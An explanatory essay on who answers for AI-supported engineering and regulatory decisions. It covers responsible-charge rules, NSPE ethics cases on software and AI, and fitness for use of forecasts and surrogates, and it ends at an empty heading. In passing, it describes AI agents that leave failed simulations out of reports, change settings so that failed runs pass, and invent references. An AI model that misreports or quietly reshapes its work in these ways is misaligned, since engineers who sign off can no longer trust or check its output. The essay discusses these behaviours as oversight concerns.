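# Who answers for AI-supported engineering and regulatory decisions: signing off a result and justifying its fitness for use

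## What is signed, who signs it, and where AI enters

A sign-off is the act by which a named person accepts a technical result for a stated use, by seal, signature or formal approval. Engineers seal drawings and calculations, planners sign recommendations, and public commissions vote on orders that their members sign. The practice predates computers and continued when simulation software replaced hand calculation. It now also covers forecasts, safety screenings, designs and reports that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced in whole or in part. These are called AI-supported results, and the person who gives the sign-off is called the signatory. What the signatory vouches for, and who has to answer if the result turns out wrong, still depend on rules and habits that developed around human work.

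### Why a name goes on the result

A person who drives across a bridge cannot check its calculations, and the official who paid for it usually cannot either. Both rely on someone who could. Licensing law makes that reliance tolerable by reserving certain work for people who have shown their competence, and by giving a board the power to take the licence away. The signature ties one such person to one piece of work. It also lasts, which matters for structures with a service life of decades. Planning and design decisions often affect communities for generations, as the ACEC Research Institute, in *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), observes, and a fault may surface long after the project team has scattered. (The institute is the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, a trade association.)

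Zana Raybon, executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, says that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge, meaning in direction and control of the work, can take responsibility for engineering in the state. Firms there commonly send technical work to other states or overseas, and a Florida engineer must still review, oversee and seal what comes back. Raybon applies the same rule to AI, which she says can assist an engineer's judgment but cannot replace it. The rule establishes who must sign, but it is little help in working out how much that person must have understood. It therefore leaves open a question Raybon herself raises, whether an engineer can truly review and approve what an algorithm produced.

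The engineer is often only the first to sign. On a large public project, the engineer vouches for the technical work. A planner then compares the workable options by their costs, their effects on people nearby and the needs they would leave unmet, and recommends one. A regulator approves or refuses it. For an electric utility in the United States, the regulator is typically a state commission with legal power over what the company may charge and, in many states, what it may build. After the decision, an auditor checks whether the people who did the design and made the decision followed the rules that bound them, and whether their records support their claims. Titles and powers differ from country to country, but each of these people relies on work done by others. For example, a commission approves a plan without redoing the engineer's calculations, and the engineer's seal does not cover whether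 the plan is worth its price.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*, a guide from the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical city that uses AI to process and sort building-permit applications. The system misses a safety problem. According to the guide, accountability for the error could rest with the vendor that supplied the system, the city that bought it, or the plan examiner who used it. All three answers are reasonable because people who ask who is accountable for an AI system's error tend to combine three ideas in one question.

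Responsibility is the duty, which comes with a role, to do something properly or to see that others do. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can ask questions and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty when something goes wrong.

In the permit example, responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on three different parties. The examiner is responsible because her job is to check every set of plans against the building code. The head of the building department, who chose the system, is accountable. After the defect comes to light, the city council summons him to explain why he trusted the system and how he supervised its use, and it can dismiss him. The vendor is liable because it promised in its contract to cover losses from missed defects, so it pays even though nobody at the company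 saw the plans. Without that clause, the city might pay instead. If the examiner holds an engineering licence, she might also have to explain herself to a licensing board.

According to Longo and colleagues, the usual remedy is to treat the system's decisions as recommendations that a human carefully reviews and approves. They think this gives a clear line of accountability but reduces automation. It establishes only the examiner's responsibility, so other arrangements must determine who answers at the council hearing and who pays the bill.

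People use accountability more loosely than the other two words. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens calls it one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against" and complains that it has come to stand for transparency, efficiency, responsiveness and good conduct generally. He notes that French, German, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent and do not yet distinguish it from responsibility. He deliberately defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

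Account-giving usually runs in stages. The actor tells the forum what was done and why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and may finally pass judgment. Scholars dispute whether the last stage needs the threat of a sanction. Bovens holds that it does, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information without commitment. He still prefers the milder phrase "may face consequences", partly because some effective forums have no formal power to punish. Ombudsmen and many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but usually have to leave enforcement to a parliament, which puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

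This narrow definition excludes openness and consultation, which often pass for accountability in technical work. A utility that posts its data and forecasting code online makes scrutiny possible, but no particular forum has to examine them, and nobody has to answer for them. Public hearings before a decision supply views to the people deciding, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct that has already taken place. He adds that accountability also works by anticipation. An engineer who expects a licensing board to ask why she trusted a forecast has a reason to work out her answer and write it down before she signs.

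Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his scheme applies fairly well to engineering because the forum need not be the actor's employer or client. It can also be a professional association or a court. Several forums can therefore examine the same decision. A licensing board may question the engineer, a legislature may question the commission, and a court may question either. A forecasting model cannot be the actor in this scheme. It can supply data about itself, but it has no obligations and cannot suffer consequences, so any account has to come from the people and organisations that relied on it. Some writers conclude that heavy enough automation leaves nobody responsible.

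### How far engineering firms have taken up AI

Many engineering firms are already adopting AI, often without comprehensive rules for governing it, according to the ACEC Research Institute. Sometimes individual staff are experimenting with it, and sometimes it arrives in software the firm already uses. The institute drew on published literature and interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, public owners of infrastructure, insurers, lawyers, licensing officials, software vendors and AI consultants. It chose them for their range of experience and warns against treating their agreement as representative of the profession. That caution is fair, particularly because some interviewees sell AI or advice about it. Still, people with opposed commercial interests, including insurers and vendors, returned to the principle that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver.

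Building Design+Construction's *U.S. engineering firms gained economic confidence entering 2026* (2026) reported rising AI adoption in the institute's quarterly survey of 628 executives at engineering and design firms. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) described architecture, engineering and construction firms as turning increasingly to AI tools while growing more aware of the risks. It quoted Dan Reynolds, the AI leader of the engineering firm Walter P Moore, on his concern with "reliability and risk".

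Longo and colleagues list products and research projects that lay out city districts, monitor concrete bridges, predict the strength of setting concrete, control heating and ventilation, track progress on building sites, turn written instructions into computer-aided drawings, and review finished designs. They use the list to show the range of tools a vendor may offer an engineer, and do not endorse any of them.

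AI's contributions vary, but four kinds cover most of what matters to a signatory. These can go wrong in different ways, so the signatory has different things to check for each.

### Four kinds of contribution, and what each leaves to check

A *learned forecast* comes from a model fitted to past data. For electricity demand, the data might be years of hourly readings together with temperature, time of day and day of the week. Fitting adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output closely matches the past data, and the forecaster then applies the fitted model to future conditions. Fitting does not require the model to represent why demand rises. If a cluster of data centres is about to open in a district that has never had one, the past data contain no example of it.

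The main remaining check is whether the past data resemble the current situation. Longo and colleagues consider a model that predicts the remaining fatigue life of steel bridge members from strain gauges and inspection records. Its training data probably come from certain bridge types, loads and climates, and it may be less accurate for others. They say the engineer should find out what data the model was trained on, compare its output with known inspection results, confirm the safety factors, and state the prediction as a range with a level of confidence. Professional judgment about repairs or load limits begins only after these steps.

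In their other, more awkward example, a city uses a model to rank its water pipes for replacement from failure and complaint records. For decades, people in poorer neighbourhoods had reported fewer leaks, or the city had acted on fewer, so the model ranks those neighbourhoods too low. Comparing its output with the same records would not expose the fault, since the records contain it too. Somebody has to bring in other evidence, such as the age and material of the pipes.

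A surrogate is a *fast learned substitute for a physical simulation* that engineers already know how to run. For example, to find out whether a grid can cope with a given pattern of demand and generation, engineers run a power-flow program. It calculates the loading on every line by solving equations that require the power entering each junction to equal the power leaving it. Each run takes time, and a planning study may need a great many. To build a surrogate, engineers solve a sample of cases in full, then train a model on them to predict the line loadings directly from the inputs. The model is fast because it does not solve the equations, but for the same reason its predictions can violate physical laws unless its designers have built those laws in.

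A surrogate can be checked without waiting for future events, as a forecast cannot, because the full simulation can supply the reference answer for any case. The difficulty is choosing which cases to run. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary simulation, but a missed overload normally goes unnoticed because nobody re-runs a case that passed. The checker therefore has to sample passes as well as alarms. A low average error offers little reassurance, because dangerous cases tend to be rare combinations of high demand and failed equipment, which are likely to be the least represented in the training sample.

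An *optimiser* proposes plans. The engineer supplies a list of possible investments, the limits any plan must respect, and a formula for scoring plans, usually a mix of cost and reliability. The program then searches the combinations. With 30 possible upgrades, each of which the utility can build or leave out, there are more than a billion combinations, and no person will ever look at most of them. An engineer can fairly easily check that a proposed plan respects the limits by simulating it in full. It is harder to check that the search didn't miss a better plan. Some methods provide a mathematical bound on how much any other plan could improve on the proposed one, but not all do.

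The formula needs a different sort of scrutiny because it sets how much money is worth spending to avoid a given amount of interrupted supply. That is a judgment about the public's interests, even when it is stored as a number in a settings file. Optimisation can also make other models' errors worse. A program that searches for high-scoring plans tends to select plans whose scores are too high, including some that look cheap or reliable only because the forecast or the surrogate is wrong. An engineer therefore has reason to test the winning plan harder than a plan picked at random.

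A *language model* writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. When connected to software tools, it becomes an agent that can open files, launch simulations, read the results and choose a further step. A familiar fault of language models is that they make up facts and references. Longo and colleagues warn that such errors are hard to spot without knowledge of the subject because the prose is convincing, and they advise engineers to proofread even AI-written minutes, where technical terms can be wrong. The reviewer of an AI-drafted report has to trace its numbers back to the calculations that produced them and confirm that its sources exist. If an agent did the work, the reviewer also has to check which runs it made, which settings it changed and which results it left out, because a report can omit a failed simulation even when every sentence in it is accurate.

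AI-assisted drafting already appears in the profession's own publications. The ACEC Research Institute discloses that AI tools supported the analysis and editorial drafting of its study of AI risk, and says the conclusions reflect the author's judgment and responsibility.

AI agents can now take on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task at which it predicts a system will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's existing tasks.

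Those tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the figures do not transfer directly to a grid study. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that the same update found models weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives uneven results for real work too, putting its agents' success on the company's own research tasks of four to eight hours at 35% in October, up from 13% in March. A person signing for such work needs to know which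 kind of task the agent had.

### An invented case: two plans for a power grid

A power utility has to reinforce its grid and must choose between two plans. The utility is invented, and so are all its figures.

The utility forecasts demand with a learned model. A surrogate then screens 20,000 operating cases for overloads. Each case is one combination of demand, generation and equipment out of service, and an overload means that a line or transformer would carry more power than its rating allows. An optimiser offers two plans:

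| | Cost | Unserved energy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 300 million dollars | 900 MWh a year |
| Plan B | 340 million dollars | 300 MWh a year |

Unserved energy is electricity that customers would have used but the grid could not deliver. One megawatt-hour (MWh) is roughly what an average American home uses in a month. Both figures for unserved energy depend on the forecast and on whether the screening caught the overloads that matter.

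A language model drafts the report that presents the two plans. An engineer seals the report, a planner recommends one of the plans, and a public commission approves it. An auditor later examines the decision using whatever records the others kept.

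## What an engineer's signature attests

When the engineer in the invented utility seals a report comparing Plan A with Plan B, she declares that she directed the work behind it and understands it well enough to answer for it. Licensing rules treat her seal mainly as a statement about her part in the work, rather than as a promise that the figures are right. An engineer who has done both can still be wrong, and she breaks the rules if she seals a calculation she had no part in, even if it is correct.

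### Responsible charge

North American licensing law calls this role responsible charge, which in the United States is usually defined as the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. This definition comes from the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of US states and territories. Each state decides how much of the model law to adopt, so the details vary.

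The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, sets a demanding standard. Its position statement *Responsible Charge* (No. 10-1778) requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions herself or supervise the people who make them. Someone who had no part in the design and only reviews drawings after others have prepared them is not in responsible charge, however careful the review.

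Unlike that statement, which is a society's opinion, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* bind every engineer licensed in the state. Rule 21 NCAC 56 .0701(d) forbids an engineer to seal work unless she has had full professional knowledge and control of it. She must have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and use it while the work is in progress as well as at the end. She must personally know the scope and limitations of the work, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that she knows the work. If the board doubts that she was in charge, she has to prove it, partly from records she kept.

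The current wording took effect in May 2024. Tripp (2024), the board's counsel, explains the change in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*. Under the old rule, an engineer could be in responsible charge only of her own employees' work. The new rule also covers work by subcontractors and other outsiders. The test now depends on what the engineer knew and controlled rather than on whom she employed, which makes it easier to apply to work by software, although nobody seems to have drafted it with software in mind.

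California gives engineers more flexibility over timing. Section 404.1 of the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023) puts an engineer in responsible charge if she "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions before anyone implements them. If others supply design criteria or recommendations, she must decide whether they apply to the project before she uses them. She must be able to answer questions from licensed engineers competent in the same field. She has to show only that she made or approved the decisions and knew enough to do so, not defend them as she would under cross-examination.

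California's board also lists the decisions it has in mind, including choosing which alternatives to investigate and comparing them. In the utility's case, an optimiser did much of that work when it searched the possible upgrades and offered two plans. A California engineer sealing the report would have to review and approve that choice as well as the line loadings. Another engineer might ask her which upgrades the optimiser could choose from, or why it offered no plan at 320 million dollars, and she would need a better answer than that the program didn't suggest one.

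An engineer's signature does not guarantee that the result will prove correct. California's rules expressly separate responsible charge from financial liability, and they define negligence as a failure to use the care that licensed engineers in good standing ordinarily use in similar cases. A wrong demand forecast is therefore not misconduct in itself, but an engineer may commit misconduct by sealing a forecast she cannot discuss, even if it proves accurate.

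### Two older cases about software

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considers real and hypothetical cases under the society's code of ethics. Its opinions guide engineers but do not have the force of law. The code forbids engineers from signing plans "not prepared under their direction and control", and the board interpreted those words for computer-aided work long before it considered AI.

In 1990, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered engineers who sealed documents that they or their staff had produced with computer-aided drafting and design software. Its opinion, *Use of CADD System* (Case 90-6), revisited an earlier ruling, Case 86-2, about the chief engineer of a large firm. He had sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail, because the firm had too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. He had helped set the design requirements and answered technical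 questions as they came up. The board had found his conduct unethical because it read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to carry out every task in preparing the plans.

Many engineers protested that this put ordinary practice in breach of the code. The board relented in Case 90-6, reasoning that a code should not set an impossible standard. An engineer could seal plans that others had prepared, with or without software, provided the plans were "checked and reviewed by the engineer in some detail". The chief engineer's excuse would still have failed, since he had not checked the plans. The board also described how an engineer may be tempted to adopt a solution she does not fully understand because the system has worked well before. AI has made this temptation more common.

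Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), concerns a chemical engineer with no experience of designing buildings or roads. He orders a CD-ROM advertised as letting users design highways by pointing and clicking, and begins to offer design and construction services. The board found this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill. He did not know enough to carry out the detailed check that Case 90-6 requires. An engineer therefore needs to be competent in the subject before using the software.

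### Case 24-2: a checked report and unchecked plans

The board's first full opinion on current AI tools, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), describes an environmental engineer with two jobs for the same client. One is a report on a groundwater contaminant of emerging concern, with an analysis of monitoring data from a site the engineer has observed for over a year. The other is a set of plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer is technically strong but less confident in their writing, and the mentor who used to review their drafts has retired. The engineer uses AI for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool they have never used before.

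For the report, the engineer gave the AI the client's information, refined the prompts a few times, and reviewed the draft thoroughly. They checked key facts against journal articles and ran searches to make sure the wording did not copy existing text. They gave the plans a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client thought the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client also found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

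The board concluded that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, because the engineer knew the subject and had checked the draft much as they would have checked an intern's. With the plans, the board took the missed errors as a sign that the engineer had not been diligent enough. It found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing and delivering the work without keeping responsible charge of the AI drafting tool and its output. It did not object to the tool itself.

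The report also drew criticism because it lacked citations to technical authorities and because the engineer had entered the client's private information into the AI software without permission. NSPE's board said that using an open-source tool in this way amounted to placing the information in the public domain. That claim is too broad, because a firm can run an open-source program on its own computers without sending data to anyone. "Open-source" describes the terms on which people may use and alter a program's code, not where the data go, which the engineer needs to know.

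The board's different verdicts on the report and the plans are easy to accept, but its reasons for them are harder to reconcile. Against the plans, it quoted NSPE's position statement, under which review after preparation is not enough. Yet it cleared the report largely because the engineer had reviewed the draft after the AI prepared it. There are ways to reconcile the two. The engineer had watched the site for a year and gathered the source material, so their involvement began before the draft existed. A paragraph describing a contaminant also contains few engineering decisions, whereas almost every dimension on a plan is one. But the board made neither argument. It stressed how well the engineer had checked each document, comparing the report with sources that did not come from the AI but only skimming the plans. That emphasis is closer to the standard of Case 90-6 than to the position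 statement.

The opinion also relies on hindsight. If the drafting tool had happened to produce sound plans, the engineer's review would have been just as cursory, but the client would have had nothing to complain about. An engineer has to decide how much checking is enough before anyone knows whether there are errors to find. For these plans, she would at a minimum need to look on the drawings for each safety feature in the local regulations. Reading the drawings alone is a weak test, because a missing feature is easy to overlook.

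### Whether to tell the client

NSPE's board gave two different answers on disclosing AI use in the same opinion. In its discussion, it reasoned that AI had fundamentally shaped both the report and the plans, which warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit for engineering work. In its formal conclusion, it found that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it, as with other design software. It encouraged them to consider disclosure where AI plays a significant role.

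Reading the discussion as describing good practice and the conclusion as setting the minimum doesn't fully resolve the conflict. The board's remark that no universal guideline yet requires disclosure supports this reading, but the code makes giving credit a duty, so the engineer had to disclose the use of AI if that rule covers it.

It would be better to drop the argument from credit, because rules about credit protect people whose work others might pass off as their own, and a drafting program has no such interest. Clients have other reasons for wanting to know whether one was used. The answer affects how closely they should check the work and may reveal where their information has gone.

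Confidentiality also narrows the board's "no duty" conclusion. The code forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent, so an engineer who wants to send that information to an outside AI service has to ask the client first, and she can hardly ask without mentioning the service. The conclusion therefore matters mostly when the software runs inside the firm or the material is not confidential.

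A useful disclosure of AI assistance can be short, as long as it identifies the parts that AI drafted and describes how the engineer checked them. A line at the back of a report saying only that AI may have assisted gives the client nothing to act on, and it might lead them to distrust sound work. In Case 24-2, the engineer would have had to admit in an honest disclosure that the plans had received only a cursory review. Having to write that might have led the engineer to check the drawings again.

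A duty owed to clients would not cover everyone who relies on the work. In the invented case, the utility knows that AI produced the forecast and the screening, but the commission that reads the sealed report may not.

### How far AI resembles an intern

NSPE's board compares the responsible use of AI to directing an engineering intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, questions the results, and accepts them only once she understands them and is satisfied that they meet professional standards. This popular comparison is apt because engineers have long sealed work that junior staff prepared, and they remain responsible if that work fails.

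The law does not treat software like a human assistant. The California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Professional Engineers Act* defines a subordinate as any person who assists a registered engineer without taking responsible charge. Software is not a person, so it is not a subordinate under that definition. In practice, an engineer who reviews a plan drafted by a program may also be the only person who has thought about it, whereas an intern who drafted the plan would have thought about it too.

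Supervisors also rely on knowing their staff. Tripp reprints ten questions that a former North Carolina board member proposed as a test of responsible charge. They include whether the engineer knows the capabilities and methods of the people doing the work, whether she trained them, and whether she can readily reach them. A supervisor learns an intern's abilities and methods over months, and an intern who can handle a hard calculation can usually handle an easy one. A language model, by contrast, may analyse a difficult problem well and then invent a reference in the next paragraph. Its supplier may also replace it between projects, so the engineer's experience with the old version may no longer be a good guide.

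Interns often show when a task is beyond them, for example by hesitating or asking for help. AI systems do this less reliably. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) lists confident but incorrect responses among the common failures of AI systems, and advises engineers to treat AI output as a preliminary input that needs verification.

Defenders of the intern comparison can reply that it describes the supervisor's duties and doesn't claim that software resembles a young engineer. NSPE's board asks for "at least the same level of scrutiny" as human work receives, and it acknowledges that AI cannot replicate mentorship or critical discussion. On this reading, the comparison sets a minimum level of scrutiny, and the differences are reasons to check AI more closely than an intern. That seems right for language models and agents, which take instructions and can revise their work.

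It is much less helpful for the utility's surrogate, the fast substitute for a full power-flow simulation, because nobody can ask a surrogate to reconsider. An engineer would do better to treat the surrogate as a measuring instrument, testing it against known values and using it only within the range she has tested.

### Whether prompting is direction and control

An engineer who works by prompting an AI can do most of what licensing rules require of a supervisor. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show supervision and control, including establishing the method of work, setting quality controls, reviewing designs and correcting errors. None of these requires her to draw anything herself, and she can type many of the necessary instructions.

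An engineer who asks a model to design a site's drainage in line with local regulations leaves it to choose the pipe sizes, the slopes and the severity of storm that the system must handle. She has made almost none of the engineering decisions, so she still has to find each one in the output and approve or change it. If she specifies all of these details in the prompt, the model is only drafting.

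A later opinion by NSPE's board shows why a careful review of the drawings may not be enough. A public agency's staff chose the repair method for each stretch of its underground utility lines, then hired a firm to draw up the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to do the design, and he supervised and reviewed the drawings. But the agency had not given him the data on the condition of the lines that he would have needed to verify its design decisions. The board held that sealing the drawings would be unethical. An engineer who reviews an AI-generated design without the information behind it is in much the same position.

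An engineer who prompts a model controls the design by checking the result against the instructions and being able to reject it. Prompting without this check is not control, because a model may ignore the prompt or, unlike conventional drafting software, produce different designs from the same prompt. Engineers can still direct a model despite this, just as they can direct staff who sometimes misread instructions.

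Asking the model for a list of the decisions it made can help, but the list will have gaps. A safety feature that the model overlooked will probably be missing from the list too, so the engineer also needs a list of requirements from another source.

### Long agent runs seen only at the end

Suppose the utility's engineer has an AI agent run detailed grid simulations overnight and does not look at them until morning. By then the agent has chosen which equipment failures to combine, used a typical rating for a transformer with missing data, and changed some settings to make failed simulations run. Can she be in responsible charge of that study?

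On a plain reading, she does not meet North Carolina's rule, which requires her to direct the work throughout its development, because she was asleep for part of it. Tripp's list includes whether the engineer was involved from start to finish and spent enough time during the work to understand the details. NSPE's statement would probably exclude her too if she only reviewed the result. California's rule is less strict about timing, since she must approve the decisions before anyone implements them, and no one implements them overnight. If she can identify what the agent decided and answer another engineer's questions about it, it may not matter when she reviewed the work.

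There is a fair case against the stricter reading, because rules about work in progress developed around projects that took people weeks. An engineer who treats the overnight run as a draft, corrects it, and orders another the next day may have more chances to intervene than a supervisor who meets staff once a week. This argument is persuasive as long as the engineer examines the decisions made during the run. If she reads only the final report, she resembles the chief engineer in Case 86-2, who trusted capable people and had more output than he could check. NSPE's board later dropped the idea that he should have prepared the plans himself, but kept the requirement to check them in detail.

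An engineer can also be in responsible charge of a study with a very large output. The utility's engineer cannot inspect 20,000 operating cases one by one, but she can review the modest number of decisions they share, such as which conditions to combine, which equipment ratings to use, and how close to its limit a line may come and still pass. Engineers could already seal large conventional simulation studies on that basis. Using the surrogate adds the decision to trust a substitute for the full simulation, and she needs evidence for that decision too.

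The safest arrangement under any of these rules is to make the agent stop whenever an engineering decision arises. It could propose the list of equipment failures and wait for her approval, then ask again before filling in missing data or discarding a failed run. This works only if she reads what she approves, and some of the overnight work would have to wait until morning.

### What binds, what advises, and who has enforced it

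The North Carolina and California rules bind the engineers licensed in those states, and neither mentions AI. Most of the documents that do mention it are advisory.

The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) interpret a binding rule, but they mix "shall" with "should". An engineer who uses AI "shall" keep responsible charge and "shall" be able to reproduce the output without AI, although the rule itself does not contain the reproduction requirement. She "should" be directly involved in reviewing work in progress, but training slides by the board's assistant executive director, *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), list this among the things an engineer "must" do. If the board brought a case, it would presumably charge a breach of the rule and use the guidelines to show how it interprets the rule.

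NCEES adopted its Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. Under it, engineers must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must check AI output independently before anyone implements it. But NCEES does not license engineers, and it asks its member boards to write their own guidelines or rules. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent to licensees that January, shares the statement for "awareness and consideration" and notes that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule.

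Professional bodies elsewhere take similar positions. Engineers Europe points out that engineers in many European countries hold personal authority to sign off work and cannot delegate it to a tool. Its note is advisory, and national law determines who may sign. ASCE policy (2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgment. In architecture, Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that the board of the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards adopted a position on AI in practice and regulation in 2024.

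NSPE goes further than these bodies by wanting anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. An engineer now answers to a licensing board for the plans she seals, but the developers of her drafting tool may not be licensed.

The annual NCEES meeting in August 2026 does not appear to have changed much. The agenda, NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), lists 96 motions, and none of their titles mentions AI. Many titles give little more than a section number, so they are not conclusive. But the 13 motions that would directly reword the model law and model rules deal with matters such as candidates' experience, references and examinations, and do not change responsible charge. Binding rules on AI therefore still have to come from individual states.

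It is unclear whether any board has disciplined an engineer over the use of AI. Evans reports 164 cases in North Carolina in the 2025 fiscal year and identifies none as being about a licensee's use of AI. He does warn that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. The lack of an identified case is weak evidence that none exists, because the board keeps an investigation of a licensee confidential until it issues a citation. About two-thirds of its engineering cases also come from the public or from other engineers, and a client who never learns that AI drafted the plans is unlikely to mention it in a complaint.

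## Fitness for use: what the signature vouches for

An engineer can direct and understand every step of a study and still get a result too weak for the decision that depends on it. When she seals the utility's report, she also vouches that its figures suit their stated use. Fitness for use means that a result is good enough, with known limits, for a particular decision. The same result can be fit for one decision but not another, so examining the result alone can't establish its fitness.

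### Sound results that are still unfit

Accuracy is how close results are to the truth, usually on average. In the utility's study, 400 of the 20,000 operating cases contain a true overload. A program that cleared every case would be right 98% of the time but would never find an overload. An inaccurate result can also be fit for use. If a forecast puts a transformer at 130% of its rating and is 5% too high, the transformer is still badly overloaded and needs replacing.

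A model is valid if it represents what its users take it to represent, and it can be valid for one quantity but not another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper in the philosophy of science, discusses climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables. Similarly, the utility's surrogate might be valid for line loadings but not have been trained on voltages. It would then give an engineer no grounds for telling the commission that voltages will stay within limits.

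A study can comply with a code and still not be fit for its intended use. Planning standards commonly require a utility to show that its grid can survive the loss of any single line or transformer. A study could meet that requirement in full without examining a heatwave in which two lines fail together. If heatwaves are the reason for reinforcing the grid, that study doesn't support the decision.

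General reliability is a record of good performance over many uses. A forecasting program may have predicted peak demand to within 2% for ten years, but that record is weak evidence of how accurate it will be in a district where the first data centres are about to open.

### Judging a model by its purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker defends an adequacy-for-purpose view, on which people should judge a model by whether it can do a particular job. The main alternative is to judge it by how accurately and completely it represents its subject. Parker (2024) points out in *Model Evaluation* that this choice affects whether an evaluator must consider anything besides the match between the model and its subject.

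On the adequacy-for-purpose view, the evaluator must also consider the user, method, circumstances and goal together. The utility's surrogate may be adequate for an engineer who reruns doubtful cases in the full simulation, but inadequate for a planner who reads only the pass or fail column. A surrogate that slightly underestimates line loadings also does more harm if the demand forecast feeding it is too low, because the two errors add up.

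Adequacy can mean that a model succeeds on one occasion, or that it succeeds reliably in a certain type of use. The engineer can vouch only for reliability, because nobody will know whether the model succeeded on this occasion until the grid has run for years. She vouches that engineers who use this tool in this way, under similar conditions, will very probably get an answer good enough for this type of decision. She can support that claim with evidence available on the day she signs, and it fits the licensing rules, under which a wrong forecast is not in itself misconduct.

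Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who generate the data are not the ones who use them. Her example comes from microbiome research, but utilities face the same problem. A metering team might fill gaps in hourly demand readings with averages, which is harmless for monthly billing but can erase the short peaks that overload a line. The team cannot judge whether its data suit a grid study it has never heard of, and the engineer doing the study may not know that the team filled any gaps.

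The objection is a good reason not to let a software supplier declare its own product fit for purpose. It is a weaker reason for the signatory to stop asking about fitness, because she knows what decision the result will support, even if the supplier does not. She needs the people who made the data to tell her how they made it. If she can't find out, she should treat fitness as unproven and look for a less demanding use. For example, the surrogate might be unproven for clearing cases but well supported for choosing which cases to simulate first.

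Deciding what counts as good enough also involves values. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, suggest that scientific assessment can accommodate ethical and practical values if it includes goals beyond finding the truth. The utility has to decide how many unnecessary simulations it will run to avoid one missed overload, and should do so before judging the surrogate.

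### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers gather evidence about a model through verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) maintains standards on all three, which are meant to support simulation results that are "trustworthy, reproducible, and defensible" in design and regulatory decisions (ASME, 2026).

Verification checks whether software performs the calculation its designers intended. An engineer can verify a power-flow program by running it on a network small enough to solve by hand. The engineer can verify less of a trained surrogate, because it does not solve the power-flow equations, but can still confirm that the surrogate reads its inputs in the right units and that the utility is running the version the surrogate's developers tested.

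Validation establishes whether the output matches the real world closely enough for the purpose. For the power-flow program, that means comparing its line loadings with meter readings from past days. Engineers usually compare a surrogate with the full simulation instead. This is convenient, but if the simulation contains a wrong transformer rating, the surrogate can match it perfectly and still be wrong. The engineer therefore needs evidence both that the surrogate matches the simulation and that the simulation matches the grid.

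Uncertainty analysis estimates how far a result could be off, and why. Suppose the utility's surrogate caught 97 of 100 known overloads in a test. The 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%, so it could plausibly miss between 2 and 34 of the study's 400 overloads. Even this range assumes that the test overloads resemble those in the study. The inputs are uncertain too, so the engineer would repeat the study with higher and lower demand.

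### Matching the evidence to the risk

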